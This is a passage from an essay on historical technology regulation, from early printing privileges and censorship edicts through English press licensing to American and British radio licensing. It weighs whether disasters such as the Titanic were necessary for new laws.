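The oldest known government grant to a printer dates from September 1469, when Venice gave Johannes of Speyer, a German immigrant, the sole right to print there for five years. Kostylo (2008), in *Commentary on Johannes of Speyer's monopoly 1469*, explains that Venice had been giving monopolies to foreign craftsmen since the fourteenth century, and she doubts that the councillors foresaw what printing would become. They wanted a useful new trade in their city. Johannes died within months, which voided the grant, and at least fifty printers worked in Venice between 1469 and 1480. If he had lived, the monopoly would probably have stopped the city from becoming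 the centre of European publishing.

Ten years later the Prince-Bishop of Würzburg, Rudolf of Scherenberg, commissioned three printers to produce a breviary (a book of daily prayers) and gave them the exclusive right to print it. According to Kawohl's *Commentary on Privilege of the Prince-Bishop of Würzburg*, the bishop's main concern was accuracy. The prayer books in his diocese were in poor condition, and an earlier attempt to get priests to correct their own manuscripts seems to have failed. The privilege therefore dealt with a problem in handwritten books that the press helped to solve.

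Authorities were regulating what printers could publish decades before Luther's theses of 1517. *Freedom of the Press?*, by Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, starts its account in 1479, when Pope Sixtus IV authorised the rector of the University of Cologne to punish people who printed or sold heretical books. The Archbishop of Mainz issued a censorship edict on 22 March 1485. In November 1487 Innocent VIII issued what History of Information lists as the first papal bull (a formal decree) about printing, and in 1501 Alexander VI issued another to control the printers of Cologne, Mainz, Trier and Magdeburg. Ferdinand and Isabella of Spain required a permit to print or import books from 1502, and in 1515 Leo X again ordered printers to get approval before publishing. In 1521, four years after Luther's theses, the Edict of Worms banned his writings and extended pre-publication censorship to the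 whole Holy Roman Empire.

### How the Mainz edict worked

The archbishop, Berthold of Henneberg, had been in office for less than a year. His church province ran from Hildesheim in northern Germany to Chur in the Alps, and his edict applied to clergy and laypeople alike. Nobody could translate a work on any subject into German, or buy or sell such a translation, without approval. Scholars from the University of Mainz, or others he had chosen in Erfurt, had to examine new translations before printing and already printed ones before sale. Offenders faced excommunication, a fine and the loss of their books.

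Berthold banned no particular titles and left Latin books alone, so educated people could still read what their neighbours could not. He also wrote to the council of Frankfurt, telling it to have one or two learned doctors inspect all the books on sale at the city's fair. The fair was a practical place for inspections because it brought together books from presses that no single ruler controlled. Rudolf of Scherenberg had the edict printed in Würzburg that May, with an order for priests to read it aloud from the pulpit.

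Berthold thought he was responding to a problem that already existed. He wrote that he had seen books of the Mass and other religious works in German in the hands of common people, and he blamed translators who wanted fame or money. He argued that German was too poor a language to carry the meaning of scripture, and that unlearned men and women could not find the true sense of the Gospels. A bishop who believed that errors of doctrine endangered souls would have considered this a serious harm, but a shopkeeper reading the Gospels in his own language for the first time presumably would not.

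The region had also seen a recent upheaval. In 1476 Hans Böhm, a young shepherd and musician, began preaching at Niklashausen, near Würzburg, that God would soon abolish taxes and social ranks. He allegedly drew crowds of up to 40,000. After his arrest, some 30,000 followers were said to have besieged the Würzburg fortress, and he was burned at the stake that July. Rudolf, the bishop who ruled Würzburg at the time, later printed the Mainz edict, and he probably remembered Böhm. But the passages of the edict that Kawohl translates don't mention Böhm, and even if the revolt did influence the censors, Böhm had spread his message by preaching, not printing.

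The edict still counts as anticipatory. The recorded harm was a number of unauthorised translations, and no printed book had yet set off a revolt or split the Church. The edict came about 35 years after Gutenberg's first printing, so the strict claim that regulation requires a disaster is false. It's harder to credit the censors with foresight. In 1487, two years after the edict, churchmen in Freising had several people check a newly printed breviary copy by copy, apparently without realising that every copy would contain the same errors. The Collingridge dilemma implies that people who understood printing this poorly should have struggled to regulate it. But Berthold only needed to know which readers he wanted to keep away from which texts, and the Church had settled that long before.

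Kawohl argues that the edict didn't rest mainly on public welfare. Berthold claimed to speak for scripture's authors, much as a publisher might claim an exclusive right to license translations. The edict protected the clergy's position as the people who explained the Bible. Rulers can often act quickly against a technology that threatens their own authority, because they don't have to wait for evidence that it has hurt anyone else. An early rule may therefore be better evidence of who felt threatened than of the danger to the public.

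### A breakdown in Venice

Venice left printers almost alone after the monopoly of 1469 ended. Its first general law on the trade, passed on 1 August 1517, addressed a problem that had built up over more than twenty years.

The problem was the privileges themselves, which were exclusive rights to individual books. Printers had asked the government for them because competition in the early years had flooded the market with editions of the same classics and bankrupted many printers. In 1493 the government gave Daniele Barbaro ten years' sole rights in a book by his late brother, and other applicants followed. *Commentary on the Venetian Senate's first Decree on Press Affairs* (Kostylo, 2008) reports that large firms then claimed entire categories of books. In 1502 the publisher Andrea Torresani asked for rights to the complete works of Aquinas, Origen, Savonarola and several others, even though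 competitors already held rights in some of them. Some people collected privileges to sell. Officials lost track of what they had granted and began adding a clause that a new privilege was valid only if nobody already had one for the same book. Smaller printers went bankrupt, pirated books or left the city.

The 1517 decree cancelled every existing privilege. From then on only the Senate could grant one, by a two-thirds majority, and only for "new books and works". Printers soon got around the word "new" by shortening, lengthening or correcting an old text and applying again. In 1533 an editor supported his application by saying he had corrected the Roman historian Ammianus Marcellinus in five thousand places. The Senate responded in 1534 and 1537 by limiting privileges to ten years, tightening renewals and specifying that a work counted as new only if nobody had published it as a whole before.

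This regulation was reactive, but no disaster prompted it. No single event turned the councillors against privileges. Printers were slowly losing business, and they could describe the loss and the government could see it. The law also had a clearer public purpose than the Mainz edict, since it let anyone print old books again. But the harm came less from the press than from the government's earlier attempt to manage it, and the government needed three laws in twenty years to correct that mistake.

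### What changed after Luther

Luther published his theses about three months after the Venetian decree. The Edict of Worms was a reaction to the upheaval that followed, but its main method was at least 36 years old. Berthold had already used it in his own province, and the upheaval gave the emperor a reason to apply it across the Empire.

The Holy Roman Empire had no administration that reached every territory, so its assemblies kept passing laws to make local rulers enforce press controls. In 1524 they ordered local authorities to supervise their presses. In 1530 they made those authorities liable for failing to do so, and in 1570 they banned presses from the countryside. According to Kawohl, local rulers gradually came to treat the duty to supervise books as their own right.

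The Catholic Church turned to lists of banned books and authors. The University of Paris issued the first formal index in 1544, and Rome issued its own in 1559 and a revised version in 1564. Venice had resisted papal pressure for decades but gave way in 1547 because its foreign policy needs had changed. That year Henry VIII of England died and the emperor defeated the Protestant princes of Germany. Venice had favoured both Henry and the princes, and it now needed new allies against the Ottomans, so it set up a tribunal on heresy to reassure the pope.

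In *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity* (2024), the economists Comino, Galasso and Graziano measured how censorship affected the main printing firms in sixteenth-century Venice. They grouped the firms by how many of the books each had printed before 1547 later appeared on an index, then compared the two groups' output before and after censorship began. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out trends that affect both groups alike. After 1559, when Venice first widely enforced an index, the output of the firms with more listed books fell by about 50% relative to the others.

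Using leading German and Swiss publishers as an outside comparison, Comino and colleagues attribute about half the gap to the exposed firms printing less and the other half to their competitors printing more. Censorship moved a good deal of business from one set of printers to another, so the gap doesn't mean that half the books disappeared. The steepest declines were in books that weren't religious, especially literature in Italian. The exposed firms also became less likely to publish living literary authors, even those no index named, which suggests that authors or printers were avoiding trouble.

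Becker and colleagues studied Europe more widely. They matched the authors on each index to a catalogue of surviving editions. In their main tests, they compared listed and unlisted authors in cities within 500 kilometres of the place that issued the index, from three decades before it to three decades after. In a 2023 draft, they estimated that the Paris index of 1544 lowered a listed author's chance of being printed in a given city in a given decade by 1.5 percentage points, or about 23%, which implies a fall from roughly 6.5% to 5%. The indexes of Louvain, Venice and Parma also had clear effects, but the researchers detected none from the Portuguese index. Cities that went on printing banned authors were also more likely to attract notable people.

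In a third study, *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) try to estimate how much censorship reduced Italian scholarship. They collected the publications of university and academy members between 1400 and 1750 and built a model in which each generation learns from the previous generation's books. In the model, suppressing 18% of unorthodox books reduces the share of unorthodox authors from 52% to 29% over about two centuries, because printers and authors move into safer subjects. Without censorship, the average log of publications per scholar would have been 43% higher, which is not the same as 43% more books. It would have been 12% higher if censorship had continued but Italian incomes had not fallen. Both figures come from simulations and depend on the model's assumptions, but they imply that censorship had about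 four times the effect of economic decline.

All three studies measure the indexes, which came after Luther. Nobody seems to have comparable figures for the rules of the 1480s, but the available evidence suggests they worked poorly. Catholic World Report's *When the Church condemned books* infers from Leo X's order of 1515 that people must have ignored the earlier one, and Becker and colleagues describe the censorship of those decades as fragmented, with uncertain results. Printing was therefore regulated without a disaster, but the rules with a measured effect came after the upheaval. A crisis may affect how hard people try to enforce rules more than whether the rules exist.

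### England, from the Stationers' charter to the Licensing Act

English control of the press followed upheaval more closely. In 1557 Mary I, a Catholic queen trying to reverse the English Reformation, granted a royal charter to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers. The company's members wanted protection from competitors, and the Crown wanted help finding books it considered dangerous. Later decrees from the Star Chamber, a royal court, built on this arrangement. The decree of 1637 limited the number of master printers to twenty and required a licence for everything they printed.

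Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, and licensing collapsed with it. Parliament restored licensing two years later, during the civil war, which prompted John Milton to attack it in *Areopagitica*. When the monarchy returned in 1660, the wartime laws became void. Charles II tried to control the press by royal authority alone, found that this wasn't enough, and asked Parliament for a law. A first bill failed in 1661 because the Commons would not exempt the houses of peers from searches. In May 1662 the king sent word that the liberty of the press had been "a great Occasion of the late Rebellion", and the Licensing Act became law nine days later.

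Like the American drug law of 1938, the Licensing Act of 1662 followed a catastrophe that people blamed partly on a technology, and it passed in a quick vote after a bill had stalled. Its contents were also old. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*, calls the act in substance a return to the decree of 1637, with lighter penalties and the consent of Parliament.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes Church and State in this period as "regulating the unknown". That fits Mainz in 1485 better than London in 1662, where the king and his ministers had lived through a civil war and thought they knew what pamphlets could do. The paper is more persuasive on why governments acted before publication. By the time officials had identified a seditious pamphlet and caught its printer, many copies might already be in circulation. Licensing was meant to stop a harmful book before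 it did any damage, but Parliament passed the English licensing law in response to damage that books had supposedly already done.

Enforcement was weak again. Nipps (2014) notes in *Cum privilegio* that perhaps three times the permitted twenty printing offices were operating soon after the act passed. Kazan's University of Chicago master's thesis, *Liberating the Press* (2023), cites a study of 458 items printed in 1668, of which only 52 carried a licence. Kazan concludes that the government never meant to license everything, and that a missing licence gave it an easy charge against a publication it disliked for other reasons.

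### Why licensing ended without a disaster

Parliament had passed the act for only two years, when nobody knew how long the restored monarchy would need it, and later parliaments had to keep extending it. It first lapsed in 1679, during a panic over an invented Catholic plot to kill the king. The opposition Whigs needed the press for their campaign to keep the king's Catholic brother James from the throne, and pamphlets multiplied. James became king anyway, and in 1685 a loyal Parliament revived the act for him. He used it to promote Catholic books and suppress replies to them, and many Protestants came to associate licensing with tyranny.

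Licensing continued after James lost his throne in 1688, and a later scandal did not end it either. In January 1693 Parliament had the licenser Edmund Bohun dismissed for approving a tract that described the new king and queen as conquerors, and it ordered the hangman to burn the tract. A few weeks later the Commons still voted 99 to 80 for a bill that extended the licensing act for a short time.

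Licensing ended in 1695. In February the Commons declined, without a recorded vote, to renew the act. The Lords put it back, but gave way in April after the Commons sent them a list of objections, mostly about trade. The philosopher John Locke had supplied many of these to his friend Edward Clarke, a member of Parliament. Locke complained that the Stationers, whom he called "dull wretches", held a monopoly on the ancient authors, printed them badly and charged too much. He also objected to licensing itself, and the Commons mentioned the danger of oppression by a new licenser, but Deazley finds that neither made the liberty of the press their main argument.

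Kazan attributes the success of these complaints in 1695, when most of them were decades old, to changes in politics and finance. A law of December 1694 required a general election at least every three years, so each party could easily imagine its opponents controlling the licenser. The new institutions of public credit, also dating from 1694, depended on the circulation of reliable news. And in 1693 the Crown had convicted the printer William Anderton of treason and executed him, which showed that it could still punish a publication harshly after it appeared. These reasons are plausible, but members left little record of their motives, so it's hard to say how much each one mattered.

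The law's expiry date also helped its critics win in 1695, because they only had to stop a renewal, not pass a repeal. When the law lapsed, the system that a civil war had helped to create disappeared. The best-organised part of the industry had wanted to keep the law, whereas Coffee's argument implies that expiry dates help the organised industry.

Bohun had warned that ending the act would be ruinous while England faced invasion from abroad and insurrection at home. The main change after the act ended was a larger press. London had about 50 presses in 1695 and 150 ten years later, and newspapers were selling 44,000 copies a week by 1704. Governments kept prosecuting authors and printers, and began to sponsor writers of their own, such as Daniel Defoe.

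The Stationers were the clearest losers, since the act had also protected their claims to particular books. They lobbied for new protection for fifteen years, and Parliament responded with the Statute of Anne in 1710, which Nipps describes as the first Anglo-American copyright law. It ended the company's permanent rights and gave authors control over their work for fourteen years, plus another fourteen if they were still alive when the first term ended.

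## Did radio licensing need the Titanic or a breakdown on the air?

The English Parliament let press licensing lapse in 1695. In 1904 the British Parliament began requiring licences for radio because nearby transmitters on similar wavelengths interfere with each other, a problem printing presses never had.

Congress had radio bills in hand before the *Titanic* sank and before the airwaves became crowded in 1926, the two crises in the familiar history of radio law. Other countries had licensed radio before the *Titanic*'s keel was laid. The ship sank in April 1912, and that August Congress passed its first law requiring radio stations to have licences. In 1926 the law broke down, new stations crowded onto the air, and Congress replaced it the next year. The First Amendment encyclopedia at Middle Tennessee State University describes the sinking as the impetus for the 1912 act, and the U.S.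 Capitol Visitor Center gives much the same account.

### The quarrel over Marconi's stations

Ships were radio's first important customers, because no cable could reach them. Guglielmo Marconi's company tried to turn its early lead into a monopoly by refusing to exchange messages with users of rival equipment. Its contract with Lloyd's, the London shipping-insurance market, barred Lloyd's coastal stations from answering ships without a Marconi set.

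Germany, which had its own radio manufacturers to protect, invited other governments to Berlin in August 1903. According to the minutes, published by the International Telecommunication Union as *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy* (1903), the delegates argued over both halves of the dilemma that Collingridge described in 1980. The British delegate, J. C. Lamb, said that nobody yet knew the possibilities or limits of the invention. The French delegate, Bordelongue, replied that the uncertain beginning was the best time to regulate, because "the longer one waits the greater the risk" of injuring established businesses. Seven of the nine delegations then backed a protocol obliging coastal stations to exchange messages with any ship, whatever its equipment. Britain and Italy, which had contracts with Marconi, withheld their support.

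Lamb's doubts didn't delay his own government for long. In August 1904 it put a bill before Parliament to require a licence for every transmitter in Britain. In the Commons debate on 10 August, the Postmaster-General, Lord Stanley, said he wanted control in time of danger. He also wanted to avoid repeating what had happened with telephones, where a private monopoly had grown up that the state might have to buy. Lord Selborne predicted in the House of Lords on 13 August that uncontrolled stations along the coast would make each other useless. Neither man mentioned an accident or a lost ship.

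Ministers rushed the bill through in the last days of the session, although there was no crisis. One MP, Thomas Lough, complained that a mistake made in such haste could do much harm. Stanley answered such fears by having the law expire in two years, and he promised that no experimenter would be refused a licence without his personal approval. The Science Museum Group holds an experimental licence from November 1905. Applicants had to prove that they were British and supply two character references. Australia's *Wireless Telegraphy Act 1905* went further and gave its Postmaster-General the exclusive right to set up stations.

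Both laws were anticipatory. Like the archbishop of Mainz, the authorities had their own interests to protect, namely defence and state control of telegraphs.

Twenty-seven countries sent delegates to a second Berlin conference in October 1906. The American ambassador, Charlemagne Tower, described the bargaining in *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State* (1906). The United States wanted every ship to exchange messages with every other ship as well as with the shore, and the chief British delegate said his side "would fight us tooth and nail". The conference put the ship-to-shore rule in the treaty and the ship-to-ship rule in a separate agreement that Britain and Italy did not have to sign. The treaty, which the US Navy printed as *International Wireless Telegraph Convention* (1907), also gave distress calls absolute priority and set up an international bureau. Under Article 19, each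 government promised to take the measures needed to carry out the treaty, or to propose them to its legislature.

The harm on record in 1906 was small. The head of the US naval delegation complained that the Marconi-equipped steamer *Vaterland* had refused information to a government vessel searching for a derelict ship. In a worse case, a Marconi station had jammed a storm-damaged government vessel that was trying to report its losses. Regulation was partly a reaction to these incidents, but neither was a disaster.

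The treaty is therefore a counterexample to Chesterman's claim about global institutions, but a modest one, because the governments reused much of the telegraph convention of 1875 and many of them already ran the telegraphs themselves.

### From the Republic to the first American ship law

The American delegates got most of what they wanted in Berlin, but the Senate refused to act on the treaty. Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963) describes the January 1908 hearings. John Griggs, a former attorney general who now ran the American Marconi company, argued that the treaty was premature and would take the company's property by forcing it to serve its competitors. A lawyer for the National Electric Signaling Company wrote that the treaty was "already out of date before adoption". Officials replied that any country could leave the treaty on a year's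 notice, and that nobody could say when the technology would have settled enough to regulate. By February the Republican senators had more or less agreed to do nothing.

On 23 January 1909 the liner *Republic* collided in fog with an Italian steamer, the *Florida*, off Nantucket. The *Republic*'s generators failed, but her only radio operator survived and called for help on emergency batteries. Other ships came, and rescuers moved about 1,650 people from the two vessels. Six people from the *Republic* died. After the rescue, the public wanted radio on every passenger ship.

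Members of Congress had introduced three bills within about two weeks, and President Theodore Roosevelt asked for a law on 8 February, but the session ended on 3 March with nothing passed. Congress approved the Wireless Ship Act in June 1910, seventeen months after the collision. The law, *An Act to require apparatus and operators for radio communication* (1910), barred ocean steamers carrying fifty or more people from leaving an American port without a skilled operator and a radio that reached 100 miles. The radio companies had good reason to support such a law, since it obliged shipowners to buy their product.

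A proposal to restrain the companies themselves failed in the same Congress. Representative Roberts of Massachusetts wanted a board of officials, businessmen and one scientist to draw up rules for all stations. A House committee approved the plan, but it went no further. The ship act may have delayed regulation. In Howeth's account, it reassured the public, newspapers lost interest, and Congress felt it had done its duty. The act also put more transmitters on the air without setting rules for sharing the airwaves.

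### What Congress had drafted before the Titanic sank

Late in 1911 the members of the Berlin convention withdrew their invitation to the United States for the next conference, in London in June 1912, because the Senate had never approved the treaty. That embarrassed the Senate more than four years of Navy arguments had. The 1910 elections had also weakened the business interests that had blocked regulation. The Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on the convention on 21 February 1912, and only the National Electric Signaling Company opposed the treaty. On 1 March a Senate subcommittee held a separate hearing on licensing bills, which the Monthly Catalog of government publications lists as *Radio communication* (1912).

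The Senate approved the convention in early April 1912. The best contemporary evidence is the New York Herald's *President Moves to Stop Mob Rule of Wireless*, published on 17 April, which put the vote "about two weeks ago". The *Titanic* sank on 15 April, about twelve days after the vote. Because of Article 19, the United States had committed itself to new radio rules before the ship hit the iceberg.

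About 1,500 people died on the *Titanic*. The steamer *Californian* had stopped for the night less than 20 miles away. Her only radio operator, Cyril Evans, had tried to warn the *Titanic* about ice, but the *Titanic*'s operator was busy with passengers' messages and told him to shut up. Evans went to bed shortly before the distress calls began. The *Carpathia*'s operator heard them from 58 miles away because he happened to be up late, and the ship rescued 712 people. Over the next day or two, amateurs and commercial operators transmitted over each other, and newspapers printed false reports that the passengers were safe. President Taft tried to find out what had happened to his military aide, who was aboard, and received about a hundred messages, few of them reliable.

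The Titanic disaster exposed harm from the way people used radio, but radio did not sink the ship, and without it there might have been no survivors. That connection is weaker than the one between diethylene glycol and the deaths it caused in 1937.

Congress passed two laws that summer. In July it amended the ship act, and in August it passed the licensing law, *An Act To regulate radio communication* (1912). This is how the main provisions of the two laws relate to the sinking:

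| Provision | Before the sinking | After the sinking |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for stations and operators | Navy proposal of November 1911 | Enacted in August |
| Exchange of messages between rival systems | Berlin convention of 1906; ship act of 1910 | Enacted in August for shore stations and ships |
| Absolute priority for distress calls | Berlin convention | Added to the American bill, date uncertain |
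| Constant watch by two operators | Passengers demanded this in November 1911, and Congress was studying an amendment | Enacted in July |
| Emergency power and a link between radio room and bridge | Not among the known drafts, though the *Republic* had shown the value of batteries | Recommended by the Senate inquiry and enacted in July |
| Limit on amateurs' wavelengths | Draft limit of 300 metres | Tightened to 200 metres, date uncertain |

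The demand for a constant radio watch came from an earlier accident. In November 1911 the steamer *Prinz Joachim* struck a reef near the Bahamas. Shore stations answered her calls, one of them from 1,100 miles away, but no ship did, because most carried only one operator, who was asleep. The passengers were indignant, and one of them, the politician William Jennings Bryan, pressed Congress to amend the 1910 law. Because everyone had survived, it took a worse accident to get the law amended.

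Historians disagree about how far the sinking of the *Titanic* explains the August law. Bill Kovarik, who writes on the history of communications, attributes the law to the radio failures that night and lists its rule on rival systems among the lessons learned. That rule would not have helped the *Titanic*, since Evans was a Marconi operator too. Howeth says it is "not correct" that the sinking was the compelling reason for the law, because the subcommittee had already reported its bill. He accepts that the disaster ensured the bill's final passage.

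The bills at the March hearing were numbered S. 3620 and S. 5334, but the law that passed was S. 6412. Senators must have introduced a revised text, so some of the changes Howeth describes as compromises may date from after the sinking on 15 April. The tighter limit on amateurs is a likely example, because Marconi operators publicly blamed amateurs for the confusion. The Senate committee that investigated the sinking asked in its report, the *United States Senate Inquiry*, for laws to prevent interference by amateurs and protect the secrecy of messages. It also urged the early passage of S. 6412, which the Senate had already approved.

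The disaster weakened the opposition. Taft had arranged a White House meeting for 16 April for the radio companies to argue their case. Griggs attended, and according to the Herald, nobody spent time on whether regulation was necessary. The Marconi company's John Bottomley later conceded that the sea was safer but thought more deliberate action would have produced a better law. His view is close to Romano's complaint about crisis legislation.

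The London conference met in June and added rules on constant watch, emergency power and the conduct of other stations near a ship in distress. *Thirty-one Signatories Soon Will Approve Convention* (New York Times, 1913) linked the Titanic to the end of opposition to requiring rival systems to exchange messages. The British government accepted this requirement six years after its delegation had threatened to fight over ship-to-ship messages.

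### The breakdown of 1926

Congress had written the 1912 act for telegraph messages, before anyone broadcast entertainment to the public. Under it, the Secretary of Commerce granted a licence "upon application", and each station chose its own normal wavelength outside the band from 600 to 1,600 metres, which Congress kept largely for the government. The act contained no instructions for the Secretary if two stations chose the same wavelength.

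This hardly mattered until regular broadcasting began in 1920. An AM radio station transmits a steady carrier wave, and if a receiver picks up two carriers at slightly different frequencies, the listener hears a whistle at the difference between them. Stations at 1,000 and 1,001 kilohertz produce a tone of 1 kilohertz, in the middle of the range of human hearing. Engineers therefore kept channels 10 kilohertz apart. By the mid-1920s the broadcasting band ran from 550 to 1,500 kilohertz, which gave room for 96 channels. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), almost 600 stations were on the air by November 1925 and 175 applicants were waiting. That is about six stations per channel, and stations could share a channel only if they were far apart or took turns.

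As Secretary of Commerce, Herbert Hoover kept order on the air mainly by persuasion. He called four national radio conferences between 1922 and 1925, at which broadcasters, manufacturers and officials agreed how to divide up wavelengths, power and hours. His legal position was weak from the start. In 1923 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Intercity Radio Company, that he could choose an applicant's wavelength but could not refuse a licence. Most stations cooperated anyway. Each conference also asked Congress for a proper law. The House passed a bill in January 1923, but the Senate ignored it.

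The arrangement worked only until Zenith, a Chicago radio manufacturer, challenged it. Hoover's department had allotted Zenith's station two hours a week on a wavelength shared with a Denver station. Zenith moved to a wavelength that the United States had informally left to Canada, and the government prosecuted. In April 1926 a federal judge ruled that the 1912 act gave Hoover no power to restrict the station in this way. The acting attorney general agreed in July, and Hoover announced that he would stop trying to impose such restrictions.

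According to the Supreme Court, almost 200 new stations went on the air over the next seven months, and existing ones changed wavelength or raised their power. In February 1927 Congress passed the Radio Act, which created a Federal Radio Commission. The commission could grant licences of up to three years when they served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Applicants had to give up any claim to own a wavelength.

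The breakdown was sudden and visible, but it injured nobody. The main harm was that people could not hear programmes, so under the definitions used here the 1927 act was reactive without a disaster. Much of its content also came from earlier bills. The House had passed its version in March 1926, a month before the Zenith ruling, and the Senate passed another in early July. The two chambers could not agree whether Hoover or an independent commission should hold the power. Once stations were interfering with each other, the chambers compromised on a commission that would do the licensing for a year and then hand most of it to the Secretary. Congress later renewed the commission's powers until they became permanent. The disorder most likely helped settle a dispute that might have dragged on, much as the elixir deaths may have helped the drug bill through the House.

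### Was the chaos avoidable?

In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase argued that Congress had misunderstood the problem. Many people want the same wavelength, but many people also want the same piece of land. Governments define who owns land and let people sell it, rather than appoint a commission to decide which applicant most deserves each farm. Coase thought the trouble in the 1920s arose because no one had such rights in wavelengths, and that the government could have created them and sold them to the highest bidder.

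The economist Thomas Hazlett accepts Coase's advice but rejects his history, arguing that Congress deliberately destroyed a working system of rights. His *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum* describes the rule before 1927 as first come, first served, so a station that occupied a wavelength could keep others off it. According to a summary of his argument from the Hoover Institution, a research centre that Hoover founded, owners registered these claims with the Department of Commerce and could easily sell them. The magazine Reason (2024) quotes the new commission's description of 1921 to 1926 as "five years of orderly development".

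After Hoover stopped enforcing the rule, a court began enforcing it. The Chicago Tribune's station, WGN, sued a smaller station, Oak Leaves, that had moved close to its wavelength. In November 1926 an Illinois judge sided with the Tribune, reasoning that it had acquired a right to the wavelength by using it and building up an audience. Settlers had acquired land similarly, by farming it. Hazlett (1998) argues in *Oak Leaves and the Origins of the 1927 Radio Act* that the case helped push Congress into licensing, to prevent private rights to wavelengths from taking hold.

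On this account, both politicians and established broadcasters gained from licensing. Suppose, hypothetically, that a channel earned $100,000 a year more than it cost to run. A free licence would give that profit, which economists call a rent, to whichever applicant the commission chose, and the winner would have good reason to stay on friendly terms with the officials who renewed it. Licensing also kept out new competitors, and the National Association of Broadcasters lobbied for it. A second article from the Hoover Institution, a review of Hazlett's work, quotes Hoover's memoirs as saying that "the very success of the voluntary system" had made legislation harder to get. The reviewer infers that Hoover let the system fail on purpose.

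Hoover's remark shows that he saw the political value of a breakdown, but it doesn't show that he arranged one. He did want a law, and he did not appeal against the Zenith ruling. But a court and the Justice Department had both told him that he lacked the power he was using, and continuing to use it would have invited more lawsuits.

The Oak Leaves ruling also came late, after both chambers had voted for licensing bills. Senator Clarence Dill, who wrote the Senate version, said the purpose "from the beginning" was to prevent private ownership of wavelengths. Hazlett's supporters quote this as an admission, but it also implies that the case reinforced a decision Congress had largely made. A state court's temporary order in one dispute was a weak basis for a national system. AM signals can travel hundreds of miles at night, so a station in Chicago could disrupt reception in several states,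 whose courts might have ruled differently.

In *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, Hazlett (2014) compares Coase's view that the regulation was a policy error, his own theory of rents, and the view that Congress was trying to serve the public interest. He argues that Congress must have liked the results of the 1927 law, because it re-enacted the law in full in 1934 after watching it work for seven years. This counts against the policy error explanation but does less to separate the other two. A Congress that sincerely feared private control of the air would also have renewed the law, as would one that found existing rules hard to undo, which is what Romano would expect.

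In the most recent reply, *Dispelling Revisionist Myths Regarding Spectrum Property Rights in the 1920s*, Jackson (2023) calls the superiority of property rights a myth that ignores the constraints and incentives that decision-makers faced at the time. Even if Jackson is right, Hazlett still has a strong point. The breakdown proves that stations needed some enforceable rule about who could use which wavelength, but not that they needed the 1927 act's commission to judge their merits, since an ordinary property rule would also have restrained them.

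### Why Britain chose a monopoly

Britain never had a breakdown of this kind. The 1904 act, still in force, let the Post Office refuse a licence, which American law did not let Hoover do. When the Marconi company began experimental concerts from Chelmsford in 1920, the Post Office stopped them after complaints that they interfered with other services. Amateur radio societies petitioned for their return, and by 1922 manufacturers were applying to broadcast so that people would have a reason to buy radio sets.

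Officials did not want to choose among the applicants, so they told the firms to come up with a joint scheme. The result was the British Broadcasting Company, which the leading manufacturers formed in October 1922. It began daily broadcasts in November. Its money came from a share of the ten shillings that listeners paid for a receiving licence, and from royalties on the sets its members sold.

American experience played a part in Britain's approach to radio licensing in 1922. F. J. Brown, a senior Post Office official, had spent part of the previous winter in the United States and had seen the industry there. The Postmaster-General, Frederick Kellaway, told the Commons that licensing a large number of firms would lead to chaos worse than America's, and that Britain was doing at the start what Hoover had been forced to do later. He was referring to the crowding of 1922, when most American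 stations shared a single wavelength, four years before the better-known disorder of 1926.

It is harder to say how much the warning from American interference mattered in Britain. Coase concluded in 1947 that the British monopoly began as a solution to the Post Office's administrative problem of having too many applicants. The argument that a single broadcaster served listeners better came later. The warning explains why officials wanted few stations, but they could have limited the number and still licensed two or three competing companies, so it cannot by itself explain the monopoly.

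Two committees then settled the form of the monopoly. The government appointed the first, under Sir Frederick Sykes, in 1923, because the finances were failing. Many listeners avoided the royalty by building their own sets, and many had no proper licence. The committee recommended a single licence fee and an end to royalties, and it opposed funding programmes through advertising. It also thought that a medium with so much influence over public opinion should stay under the state's ultimate control. The second committee, under the Earl of Crawford, reported in March 1926. It considered the American system of uncontrolled transmission unsuitable for Britain and proposed that a public corporation replace the company. The British Broadcasting Corporation began work under a royal charter on 1 January 1927, less than two months before the American act became law.

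Crawford's committee finished its work a month before the Zenith ruling, so the breakdown that followed cannot have influenced its recommendations, though it may have made them look wise afterwards.

### Which of the four claims survive

The British act of 1904 responded to a harm that was only predicted. Like the Mainz edict, it is a counterexample to the strict claim that societies never regulate an information technology before a disaster. The Berlin treaty of 1906 is evidence against the same claim about international regulation. British broadcasting is weaker evidence, because officials were partly reacting to problems abroad. The American laws all followed some kind of crisis, but only the *Titanic* was a large-scale disaster.

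| Case | Was a disaster necessary? | Was it sufficient? | Did it speed up the law? | Did it shape the content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio at sea | No | No, since the first bills after the *Republic* died | Yes in 1910, probably in 1912 | Strongly for safety rules, little for licensing |
| American broadcasting | No, the breakdown hurt nobody | Not tested | Probably, by forcing a compromise | Slightly |
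| British broadcasting | No | Not tested | No clear sign | A little, through the American example |

The evidence best supports the claim that disasters speed laws up, but the *Titanic* may have sped up the licensing act by only a few months. Congress already had a treaty to carry out in 1912 and a conference coming up in June. There is no sign, however, that a bill for the emergency power rule was already on its way.

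The United States licensed radio eight years after Britain, although its officials had seen the problem at least as early and had backed the 1903 protocol when Britain would not. Companies that could block a treaty in the Senate defeated them, which is the pattern Coffee describes in financial law. Companies in Britain had fewer places to take an objection because the Post Office already held a monopoly on the telegraph and ministers controlled the parliamentary timetable.

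## Did governments act against radio propaganda before it did harm?

A licensing law decided who could transmit, but a licensed station could still broadcast lies or call for violence. In September 1931, sixteen months before Hitler took power, Poland sent other governments a memorandum on "moral disarmament", which argued that reducing armies would not be enough while newspapers, films and broadcasts spread hatred. The next day the Assembly of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, asked for a study of how broadcasting affected international relations. According to Nordenstreng and Seppä (2024), in *Collaboration of the press in the organisation of peace*, that request began a five-year process that led to a treaty on what radio stations could say.

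### The treaty of 1936

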